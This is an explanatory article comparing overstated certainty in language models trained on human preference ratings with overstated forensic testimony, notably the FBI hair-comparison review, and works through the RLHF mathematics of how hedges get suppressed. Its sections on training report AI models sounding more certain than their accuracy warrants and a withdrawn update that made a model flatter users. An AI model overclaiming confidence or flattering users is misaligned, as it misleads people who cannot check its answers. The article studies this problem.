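# Overstated certainty in AI models trained on human approval, and the lessons of forensic testimony reform

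## What preference training, calibration and forensic comparison are

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to compare answers and use a large number of these judgments to adjust the model. For example, a rater might choose between two replies to a question about when a bridge opened, "It opened in 1932" and "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not sure." If the model gets such questions right about six times in ten, the second reply is more accurate because its doubt is justified. But the rater can't see how often the model is right, and the first reply is shorter and reads better. If raters tend to prefer it, training can teach the model to sound more certain than it should.

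Courts encountered overstated certainty earlier, in forensic testimony. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst testified that hair from a stocking mask "matched in all microscopic characteristics". DNA testing eventually showed that none of the 13 hairs was Tribble's and that one came from a dog. PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, recounts the case in its 2016 report to the White House on forensic methods. The analyst may have honestly described what was visible under the microscope. But nobody in the courtroom had a measured rate at which hairs from different people look that much alike, so nobody could tell how strong the evidence was.

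Both situations invite overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly than the method or the evidence supports.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

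In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer still trains the model to predict the next token, but only on examples of questions with good answers, and the model takes on the format of an assistant. Tülu 3, which had been through this stage and later ones, completed Lambert's sentence with Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

Preference training then works on whole answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The rater need not supply a correct answer and, in the simplest format, does not record how much better the winner was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists this lack of detail as a weakness of pairwise comparison. A rater who barely prefers the flat answer produces the same record as one who strongly prefers it.

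The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the instruction-tuned model, which gives any answer a single score. The score predicts how well raters would like the answer, so people don't have to rate every answer produced during the rest of training. The model intended for public use then generates many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Because the score only approximates quality, optimizing for too long produces answers that score well without being good.

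This loop includes no fact-checking step. If a hedge lowers an answer's score, the algorithm makes hedges rarer, whether or not the doubt was warranted. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, so the raters' preferences affect it more directly.

Actual practice is more complicated than this outline. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, whose newest stage rewards answers that can be verified, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers repeat the pipeline with fresh data, and they sometimes replace the human rater with a language model, which is cheaper but, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, can carry over the judging model's biases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for correctness,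 helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Human approval is therefore one of several influences on a model's wording, and developers choose how much weight to give it.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. A single answer can't show whether a model is overconfident, because even a well-calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong.

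The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the measure:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bands by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For band $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If we add another 100 answers to the 100 above, all given at 60% confidence and 60 of them right, half the answers are in a band with a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, and half are in a band with no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.10.

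The vertical bars in the formula discard the direction of the error, so a model with an ECE of 0.10 could be overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of commercial models, therefore also reports a signed gap, the average of confidence minus correctness, which is positive when a model is overconfident. However, overconfidence on hard questions can cancel underconfidence on easy ones in the signed gap. The ECE also depends on the number of bands. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten, but opposite errors within a wide band can average out.

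A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence scores aren't useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help users tell which answers to doubt.

### Probability, statement and impression

The formula accepts any number between 0 and 1, and people who talk about a language model's confidence may mean quite different numbers.

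One measure of a model's confidence is its internal probability. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of the option it picked. For free-text questions, they can sample several answers and measure how closely these agree in meaning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, and caution that internal probabilities are often miscalibrated themselves.

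Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in writing, as a percentage, a score out of ten, or a phrase. Phrases such as "I think" are hedges, and phrases such as "I'm certain" are strengtheners. An answer with neither is a plain statement.

The wording of an answer also leaves an impression, meaning the probability a reader assigns to the answer after reading it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use an invented multiple-choice question to show how this can differ from the model's internal probability. The model's internal probability is 0.46, while a reader who has seen only the explanation puts the chance that the answer is correct at 0.95. This gap can arise even when the text contains no false number. Unhedged statements leave an impression too, and chatbots have made many of them. Ulmer, Lorson and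 colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Zhang and colleagues asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. Across questions, these ratings correlated only weakly with the models' internal probabilities, averaging 0.135 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was slightly higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models (0.172 against 0.118), a difference that could be chance. However, the calibration error of the tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse, at 0.287 against 0.191. This suggests that training on raters' preferences may worsen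 calibration, but tuned models have often been through several kinds of training, so the increase cannot be attributed to preference training from this comparison alone.

Researchers have not settled whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are more trustworthy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour each, and finds that the choice of measurement can reverse the ranking even when the answers stay the same.

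Another difficulty is that phrases such as "possible" don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models are inconsistent too, using the same hedge with substantially different internal confidence on different sets of questions.

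### Similar, or from the same source

Forensic examiners who work on fingerprints, hairs, bullets or shoeprints do what PCAST calls feature comparison. They compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample of known origin to judge whether the two are associated. For bullets, they compare the marks that a gun barrel leaves. For fingerprints, the trace is a latent print, often partial or smudged, and the known prints come from a controlled setting such as an arrest. The examiner first looks at the general flow of the ridges, which can only rule a person out because many people share the same pattern. The examiner then looks at details such as where ridges fork, and sometimes at the edges of ridges and the position of pores.

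An examiner who observes that two prints share certain features can only infer that the same finger made both. That inference depends on how rare the features are and on how well examiners can compare poor impressions. PCAST gives the example of a witness who testifies that two DNA samples both have a certain stretch of a gene exactly 174 nucleotides long. More than 99.9% of people have it, though the testimony sounds impressive. In a 1991 opinion on DNA evidence, Judge John Potter wrote that without a probability, jurors cannot know whether a shared pattern is as ordinary as two eyes in a portrait or "as unique as the Mona Lisa".

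For a long time examiners inferred a common source from similarity by assuming that every finger and every gun barrel is unique. *After Uniqueness* (2018), an article written for judges, explains why this assumption would not be enough even if it were true. Every human face may be unique, but people still mistake one person for another in a bad photograph. The word "match" makes it easy to assume that similar marks come from the same source, and PCAST suggests "proposed identification" instead.

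A categorical conclusion is an opinion that a trace did or did not come from a given source, with no probability attached. The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows the department's fingerprint examiners three conclusions: source identification, source exclusion and inconclusive. It defines an identification as the examiner's opinion that the chance of the prints coming from different sources is negligible, and adds that this is a decision not based on a statistical measurement. An identification therefore involves a probability that the examiner has judged and rounded off, much as a chatbot's plain statement omits any doubt in the model's internal probabilities.

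### The likelihood ratio

An examiner can also report a forensic finding without the rounding, as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed features if the two items had the same source, divided by their probability if the items had different sources. A ratio of 1 means the finding does not help distinguish the two propositions, and a ratio of 1,000 means the features are a thousand times more probable if the items had the same source than if they did not.

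What a likelihood ratio does to a belief follows from Bayes' rule, here in its odds form. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, attaches each term to the person responsible for it:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H_p\mid E)}{P(H_d\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds: judge or jury}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H_p)}{P(E\mid H_d)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio: expert}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(H_p)}{P(H_d)}}_{\text{prior odds: judge or jury}}$$

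$E$ is the evidence, $H_p$ the prosecution's proposition and $H_d$ the defence's.

In one of Cuellar's examples, a witness in a city of two million sees a thief with red hair and brown eyes. Two hundred residents fit that description, and the police charge one of them. If the witness saw correctly, the thief was certain to fit, while an innocent resident had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting, so the likelihood ratio is about 10,000. With no other evidence against the suspect, the odds that he was the thief started at about 1 to 2,000,000, and multiplying them by 10,000 gives 1 to 200. He is very probably innocent, because about 199 other people fit the description just as well. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to him and a hundred others, the same likelihood ratio would raise the odds that he did it to about 100 to 1.

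Cuellar describes the prosecutor's fallacy as treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds. Here, that would mean telling the jury that the odds of the man's guilt are 10,000 to 1, which is correct only if the odds were even before the evidence was considered.

An examiner therefore also cannot conclude from the comparison alone that someone is probably the source. *After Uniqueness* describes a hypothetical case in which fresh blood at a crime scene matches Elvis Presley's DNA profile, with a likelihood ratio of one million. Given the same laboratory result, an examiner who starts from even odds would put the probability that the blood is Elvis's at more than 99%, while one who believes that Elvis died in 1977 would put it at zero.

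The likelihood ratio has weaknesses too. DNA analysts can use databases to estimate how rare a profile is, but examiners in many other fields must rely on experience. Cuellar analyzes a murder case in which the key evidence was a zipper pull. The ratio depended on how many zipper pulls of other kinds there were in the state, and an examiner could only guess that number. Cuellar also notes that some statisticians doubt that Bayes' rule entitles a juror to adopt someone else's ratio.

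### Who decides what a statement is worth

In an American criminal trial, the examiner chooses how to word the testimony, within any rules that apply, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The model instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lets jurors accept or reject an expert's opinion and give it as much weight as they think it deserves. Jurors often lack the knowledge to judge this well. PCAST points out that they could judge how telling it is when two halves of a torn ransom note fit together, but most could not do the same for a match in the length of a gene. They get some help, because the judge must first find the testimony relevant and reliable, and the defence can cross-examine the examiner.

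A chatbot's user usually has to decide alone whether to trust an answer. Ulmer and colleagues observe that users can assess only the response, and that people increasingly ask these systems for information they lack, which leaves them poorly equipped to notice an implausible answer. Asking the model how sure it is produces another statement of confidence from a model whose training may have rewarded sounding sure.

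## How forensic examiners came to overstate their findings

Transcripts of what forensic examiners tell juries are expensive to obtain, and nobody collects them systematically. *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) was the first study of them in the cases of people whom DNA testing later exonerated. Brandon Garrett is a law professor, and Peter Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Prosecution analysts had testified at the trials of 156 exonerees, and Garrett and Neufeld obtained transcripts for 137 of them. In 82 of these cases, or 60%, an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data behind it. The 72 analysts responsible came from 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses can't account for the pattern.

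One of the exonerees was Gary Dotson, whom an Illinois jury convicted of rape in 1979. The analyst told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11% of white people have. But the victim was type B too, and the sample contained her fluids, so the type B substances could have come entirely from her and any man could have left the semen. The laboratory method was sound, but the testimony implied a likelihood ratio of about 9 (1 divided by 0.11) when the true ratio was 1.

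The 60% figure doesn't measure how common invalid testimony was in American courts. Most exonerees had been convicted of rape, where DNA is often decisive, and most of the trials took place in the 1980s. The sample also contains no acquittals, so we can't use it to check whether analysts overstated their findings just as often in trials that ended in acquittal. If they did, the overstatement may have made little difference to verdicts.

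### The FBI's review of hair testimony

A larger review covered only microscopic hair comparison. An examiner using this method compares more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of a sample, often about 50 hairs, from a known person. Hairs from one head vary, and nobody had measured how often different people's hairs look alike. A leading researcher in the field argued as early as 1976 that examiners should say only that a person could be the source of a hair, and specialists came to accept this.

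FBI hair examiners continued to claim more than their method could support. In 2012, the FBI agreed to review their testimony after three men were exonerated, each of whom had been convicted partly on testimony from a different FBI hair examiner. The FBI and the Justice Department worked with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, and the four organisations first agreed on what examiners could validly say. An examiner could say that someone belonged to a pool of possible sources, but could not suggest how large the pool was or how rare such a match would be.

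The joint statement *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (Innocence Project, 2015) reported that examiners gave testimony incriminating the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed by then, and made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Of 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. Thirty-five of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Registry of Exonerations, reports that by 2018 errors had been found in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

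These figures measure how witnesses worded their testimony, not how often hair comparison itself was wrong. A witness could be right or wrong about whose hair it was, whether they overstated the match or described it cautiously.

The reviewers looked for three types of error, one of which was naming a single person as the source of the hair. State analysts made this error too, and Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's categories to their testimony. At John Jerome White's 1980 trial for sexual assault in Georgia, for example, the analyst testified that hairs from a bedsheet were similar enough to White's "to say they have the same origin".

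Baseless statistics were the most common error. Arnold Melnikoff, who directed Montana's state crime laboratory, testified in three cases that a head hair had a 1 in 100 chance of matching the defendant's by coincidence. He gave the same figure for pubic hair, then multiplied the two to get 1 in 10,000. He had no data for either figure, and the multiplication would have been wrong even if he had, because it assumes that the characteristics of a person's head hair and pubic hair are independent. If people with similar head hair tend to have similar pubic hair, a coincidental match on both is much more likely than 1 in 10,000. The reviewers also counted probabilities expressed in words as baseless statistics, such as an examiner's statement that there was "only a very remote possibility" of another source.

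The remaining error was to cite experience as proof of accuracy. Michael Malone, an FBI examiner, told a federal jury in 1990 that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice been unable to tell apart hairs from two different people. To know this, he would have needed to know whose hairs they all were, which examiners don't know in casework. When two people's hairs look the same, the examiner reports a match and has no reason to record a mistake, so he can grow very confident over a long career without ever having his accuracy measured.

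The reliability of the 93% figure depends on how the reviewers applied these categories. Outsiders can't check this because the FBI has not released the transcripts, the names of the cases or a full account of its coding. Some of the distinctions were subtle. Reviewers accepted a statement that a hair was consistent with the defendant's hair sample, but rejected one that it was consistent with having come from the defendant. The legal scholar David Kaye, whose criticism Cole and colleagues discuss, considers both statements scientifically acceptable, though a jury might misread them. He argues that the review mixed claims that lacked scientific support with claims that were merely easy to misunderstand.

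The partners in the review also disagreed. At Joseph Sledge's trial, an examiner had testified that hair, unlike fingerprints, could not identify a person, but also that the hairs he compared were alike "in all respects". The FBI's reviewers first judged the testimony appropriate. The Innocence Project and the defence lawyers objected to the "in all respects" claim, and the Justice Department eventually told Sledge's lawyers that the testimony was erroneous.

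The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) emphasised that the overstatements favoured prosecutors. This was almost inevitable, because the reviewers selected testimony that had incriminated a convicted defendant and then looked for exaggeration. They did not look for examiners who had understated evidence in the defendant's favour.

### Written reports and spoken testimony

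By 2018 the reviewers had also read 1,729 of the FBI's written laboratory reports, from cases for which they had no transcript. Half of the reports contained an error, compared with 93% for testimony, so Cole and colleagues describe erroneous statements as 86% more common in testimony than in reports. They think the most plausible explanation is the pressure to convict at trial.

If they are right, the courtroom audience helped to produce the overstatement. The laboratory and the method were the same in both sets of documents, but in court the examiner was answering lawyers in front of a jury. Peter De Forest, a forensic scientist, complained of this at a symposium the FBI hosted in 1985. He said examiners would write in their reports that two hairs could share an origin, then add in court that thousands of examinations had never turned up two people with the same hair.

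However, Cole and colleagues also point out that testimony is longer than a report, and length alone could account for the whole gap. The reviewers counted a document as erroneous if it contained a single error. Suppose that a short report has an even chance of containing one. Testimony four times as long, by an examiner with exactly the same habits, would contain at least one error with a probability of

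$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$$

if each stretch of testimony carries the same independent risk. That is almost exactly the rate the reviewers found. Reports also followed templates, which left less room for improvisation.

The two sets of cases probably differed as well. Many of the reports may come from cases that ended in guilty pleas, while the transcripts come from trials. Cases tend to go to trial when the other evidence is less clear, and an examiner may then feel that more depends on the hair. At Santae Tribble's trial, for example, the prosecution had little besides a police informant and the hair, while several witnesses supported Tribble's alibi, according to *Bad Hair*, an article on how the courts responded to the scandal.

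The best test would compare reports and testimony from the same cases, but Cole and colleagues could do this for only one. In the case of Emerson Stevens, the FBI examiner Myron Scholberg reported that a hair was like the victim's and could have come from her. He repeated this at the trial, but also said that the hair had "a unique pattern". According to the prosecutor's closing speech, he added that he was unlikely to find two people whose hair he couldn't tell apart. Scholberg therefore made a stronger claim about the same hair at trial than in his report, though one case can't show how often that happened.

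Examiners also overstated their findings in half of the written reports, where they faced no jury and no questions from lawyers. The courtroom alone can't easily explain this, though testifying may have made an existing habit worse.

### State and local examiners

Cole and colleagues also compared FBI examiners with state and local examiners who testified in similar trials. They found 99 exoneration cases in which a state or local examiner had linked a hair to the defendant or the crime, and judged the evidence by the FBI's standards, as far as they could reconstruct them. The evidence was erroneous in 39% of the cases.

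| Evidence | Number reviewed | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| FBI testimony | 484 transcripts | 93% |
| FBI written reports | 1,729 reports | 50% |
| FBI evidence in exoneration cases | 19 cases | 84% |
| State and local evidence in exoneration cases | 99 cases | 39% |
| State and local testimony in Texas convictions | 58 transcripts | 43% |

The Registry's researchers often had to work from court rulings and news stories, so they may have missed errors that a full transcript would reveal. But in the 28 of 99 cases where they had a transcript, the error rate was even lower, at 32%. The Texas figure comes from a state commission that had transcripts for every case. None of the Texas convictions had ended in exoneration, which suggests that examiners' testimony in wrongful convictions is not unusual compared with their testimony in other cases.

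The state and local figures show that strict coding doesn't by itself produce an error rate above 90%. They also weaken the argument that courtroom pressure led examiners to overstate their findings. State and local examiners faced juries, prosecutors and cross-examination too, yet most of them stayed within the limits that FBI examiners regularly exceeded.

The two groups may still have experienced court differently. A local examiner may spend a career in front of the same judges and lawyers, while an FBI examiner may appear in a given court only once and have less reputation to lose there. Cole and colleagues suggest this explanation, but note that familiarity could equally make local examiners bolder.

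### What courts asked for and what they tolerated

Any incentive for examiners to overclaim was less direct than a reward model's score, and none of these studies shows that laboratories paid or promoted them based on convictions. If courts rewarded overclaiming, they did so by asking for firm answers and accepting them.

Legal custom encouraged certainty. Lawyers often asked experts to state opinions to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and some courts expected the phrase, although it has no scientific definition. But this custom probably explains little of the hair testimony, because Cole and colleagues found such wording in six of the 99 state and local exoneration cases and in none of the 19 FBI cases.

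Prosecutors had a reason to want statistics from hair examiners. Blood typing came with population figures, as DNA profiling later did, and an examiner who could say only that a hair "could have come from" a defendant sounded weak by comparison. Cole and colleagues cite allegations, from a lawsuit over one of the wrongful convictions, that prosecutors let hair examiners know they wanted such figures. Some prosecutors also exaggerated the examiners' findings. At Michael Tillman's murder trial in Chicago in 1986, the examiner said that a hair from the victim's bathroom was similar to Tillman's, and the prosecutor told the jury that it was Tillman's.

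Sometimes the pressure came from the judge. At Drew Whitley's murder trial in Pennsylvania in 1989, the examiner first said the hair fragments were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's. The defence lawyer questioned her about the term, and the judge then asked repeatedly whether the hairs were consistent or not. She said they were, then withdrew the answer. When the judge asked whether she could limit the number of possible sources, she replied that the hairs "would have come from one individual". She may have meant only that all the fragments came from the same person, but the jury could easily have thought she meant Whitley. This could have happened without anyone wanting a conviction, because the judge wanted a clear answer that the examiner's evidence didn't support.

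Cross-examination could draw out doubts, but the prosecutor could then question the examiner again. In Michael Blair's 1994 trial in Texas, the defence got the examiner to concede that a hair can't identify a person. The prosecutor then got him to agree that two of the hairs came either from Blair or from someone with exactly the same characteristics. This was true, but the jury couldn't learn from it how many people shared those characteristics.

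These studies can't show whether strong wording won cases. The FBI reviewed only cases that ended in conviction, so nobody can compare its figures with the testimony in acquittals. Juries also convicted innocent people on cautiously worded hair evidence, so it is uncertain how much exaggeration helped prosecutors.

There is better evidence that courts failed to penalise overclaiming. In the trials that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed, defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about invalid testimony and rarely had their own experts. When they challenged the testimony, judges seldom granted relief. In 1995, a federal district court in Oklahoma ruled that hair testimony was inadmissible even though the examiner had acknowledged that the hair might be someone else's. An appeals court held that the lower court had applied the wrong standard, and other courts kept admitting such testimony for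 years.

### Training, laboratory culture and bias

Practices in the FBI laboratory, rather than in the courtroom, may explain why its examiners erred so much more often. Over 25 years the FBI taught two-week courses to several hundred state and local hair examiners, and the Innocence Project statement acknowledges that the courses included some of the same flawed language. Notes from one student, the Oklahoma analyst Joyce Gilchrist, suggest that the FBI taught her to get around the rule against naming a source by telling jurors how rarely she had seen hairs from different people match.

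Myrna Raeder, a law professor quoted in The Independent's *FBI Lab's woes cast a growing shadow*, argued that the FBI's elite analysts, by exaggerating, told everyone else that "anything goes". The evidence that others took up the practice is mixed. In 15 state and local exoneration cases, Cole and colleagues could confirm that the FBI had trained the examiner, and the error rate was 80%, close to the rate for the FBI's own examiners. But the sample is small, and four of the cases involved the same examiner, Gilchrist. The FBI probably also trained many of the other state and local examiners, who were more careful.

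The FBI commissioned its own inquiry into the causes from the consulting firm ABS Group, which reported in 2018. As Cole and colleagues summarise, the firm mainly blamed insufficient leadership and overconfident laboratory managers. Examiners had too much freedom over what they said in court, and they saw themselves more as detectives than as impartial scientists. The laboratory kept little documentation and had no explicit criteria for when a statement went beyond the science.

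Cole and colleagues think this culture is the most likely reason for the difference between FBI and other examiners. It fits the high error rate in written reports, which the courtroom setting doesn't explain well. But it is an explanation after the fact, and nobody has measured the culture of the state laboratories in the same way, so we can't tell whether those whose examiners exaggerated less had stronger leadership or better documentation.

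Another possible cause is cognitive bias, the tendency to see what one expects. An examiner who knows that the police have a confession may find it easier to see a resemblance between two hairs. But this mainly explains mistaken comparisons. It doesn't directly explain why an examiner who correctly saw a resemblance would attach an invented probability to it. Bias could contribute indirectly, by making an examiner feel sure of a suspect's guilt and so less inclined to mention other possible sources of the hair.

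Many examiners may have believed what they said. The president of the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI defended them, arguing that the science of hair comparison had never been in question and that examiners had used their experience to extrapolate probabilities. But two former heads of the FBI's hair unit, including Scholberg, said in hindsight that they had not received proper training to answer how often different people's hairs might appear to match. An examiner who never learned that the answer was unknown could sincerely overstate a match, even without any reward for doing so.

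### Errors that rarely came back

Wider evidence also suggests that individual misconduct was only part of the problem. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) describes a study in which the consultant John Morgan analyzed 732 exoneration cases and 1,391 forensic examinations. He sorted the errors into five types: misleading reports, wrong identifications or classifications, faulty testimony, errors by lawyers and judges, and failures to collect or disclose evidence.

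Of the 143 hair examinations, 59% involved at least one error, but only 20% involved a wrong identification or classification. Morgan concluded that most of the errors in hair testimony conformed to the standards of their time. The field had long agreed that hair can't identify a person, but its standards were loose enough that an examiner could overstate a match without breaking any rule. A committee at the 1985 symposium proposed wording for reports and testimony, some of which the FBI would now count as exceeding the science, and the bureau did not formally adopt even that guidance.

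By contrast, Morgan traced almost all the fingerprint errors to fraud or to uncertified examiners who had clearly violated basic standards. He estimated that better technology, testimony standards or practice standards might have prevented about half of the wrongful convictions overall.

Morgan's percentages do not apply to ordinary casework, because he started with exonerations that the Registry had already linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. The errors also can't be assumed to have caused the convictions. Jon Gould, who has studied wrongful convictions, calls problems like flawed forensic science and mistaken eyewitnesses "factors" rather than causes, because earlier studies had no control groups. In 68% of the 125 hair-evidence exonerations that Cole and colleagues analysed, someone had also falsely identified the defendant, and some defendants had falsely confessed, so juries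 might have convicted without the hair evidence.

Morgan's main recommendation is that forensic science investigate serious errors to prevent new ones, as air traffic control does. Forensic science has lacked such follow-up, and hair examiners could go decades without learning that they had been wrong. Malone testified against Donald Gates in 1982, and DNA testing did not clear Gates until 2009.

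Even when the authorities knew of a problem, the people affected often did not hear about it. In 1996 the Justice Department set up a task force to follow up cases involving FBI examiners whose work had been criticized. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2014) later examined how the task force had handled those cases. The task force had sent only eight of 64 death-penalty cases to an independent scientist, and the Inspector General's office found evidence that the resulting reports reached the defendants in only two of the eight.

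The FBI Laboratory now has a programme for checking its examiners' testimony, but the checks depend on getting the transcripts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at 164 occasions between 2011 and 2015 when examiners from the laboratory's chemistry and trace evidence unit testified. The laboratory had not obtained or evaluated the transcripts for 78 of these, saying that transcripts were difficult to locate and that courts did not reply. GAO tried to find the missing transcripts itself and obtained 36.

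## How preference training can reward confident answers

Nobody recorded how much prosecutors and judges valued a hair examiner's strong wording, so we can only guess how much their approval influenced examiners. In preference training, the reward is a number, so researchers can give a reward model the same answer with and without a hedge and see which version scores higher. They can also look for the effect in the rater choices used to train the reward model, and in the wording of the finished model's answers.

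### From raters' choices to a score

Each record in the training data consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model has to turn many such records into a score $R(x,y)$ for any answer. Developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

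$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\bigl(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual pairwise loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

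$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 to the average when the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points less.

Suppose that raters compare many pairs of answers that differ only in that one has a hedge, and that they prefer the unhedged answer 55% of the time. Raising the score of unhedged answers lowers the loss on those 55% of pairs and increases it on the other 45%. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.55, which gives a gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

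So the reward model can learn to penalise hedges even if no rater feels strongly about them.

### From a score to a habit

The developer then trains the language model to earn higher scores without drifting too far from the model it started as. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ over possible answers that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

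Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare a hedged answer with a plain one:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hedged})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{hedged}} - R_{\text{plain}}}{\beta}\right)$$

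At the optimum, the odds of hedging are the old odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the hedged answer's reward minus the confident answer's. DPO aims for the same optimum, but computes each answer's score from the trained model's own probabilities.

Suppose the starting model hedges in half its answers to some question. With a reward difference of -0.20 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of hedging fall about 7.4-fold. The trained model then leaves out the hedge in about 88% of its answers, even though the raters rejected the hedged version only 55% of the time.

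The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the model would hedge in 45% of its answers, the same rate at which raters preferred the hedged version. At 0.2 it would hedge in 27%, and at 0.05 in less than 2%. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

The effect also depends on how often the model hedged before preference training. If it hedged 95% of the time on a question that was hard for it, the same reward gap would reduce that to 72%. If it always hedged on that question, the gap would change nothing, because the formula only shifts probability between wordings the starting model already uses. Preference training therefore reduces hedging most, in percentage points, where the model hedged inconsistently.

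Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution (their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here) to explain why models become more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user's mistaken belief. More generally, they show that training makes any feature of an answer more common if the starting model's answers with that feature tend to have larger values of $e^{R/\beta}$ than those without it, and less common if they tend to have smaller values.

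The example assumes that the answers differ only in the hedge, that raters reject hedges equally often whether or not the answer is right, and that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices. It also assumes that the reward model was trained on unlimited data and that the algorithm has found the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions, and acknowledge that limited data, imperfect reward models and limited computing power could change how much amplification occurs in practice.

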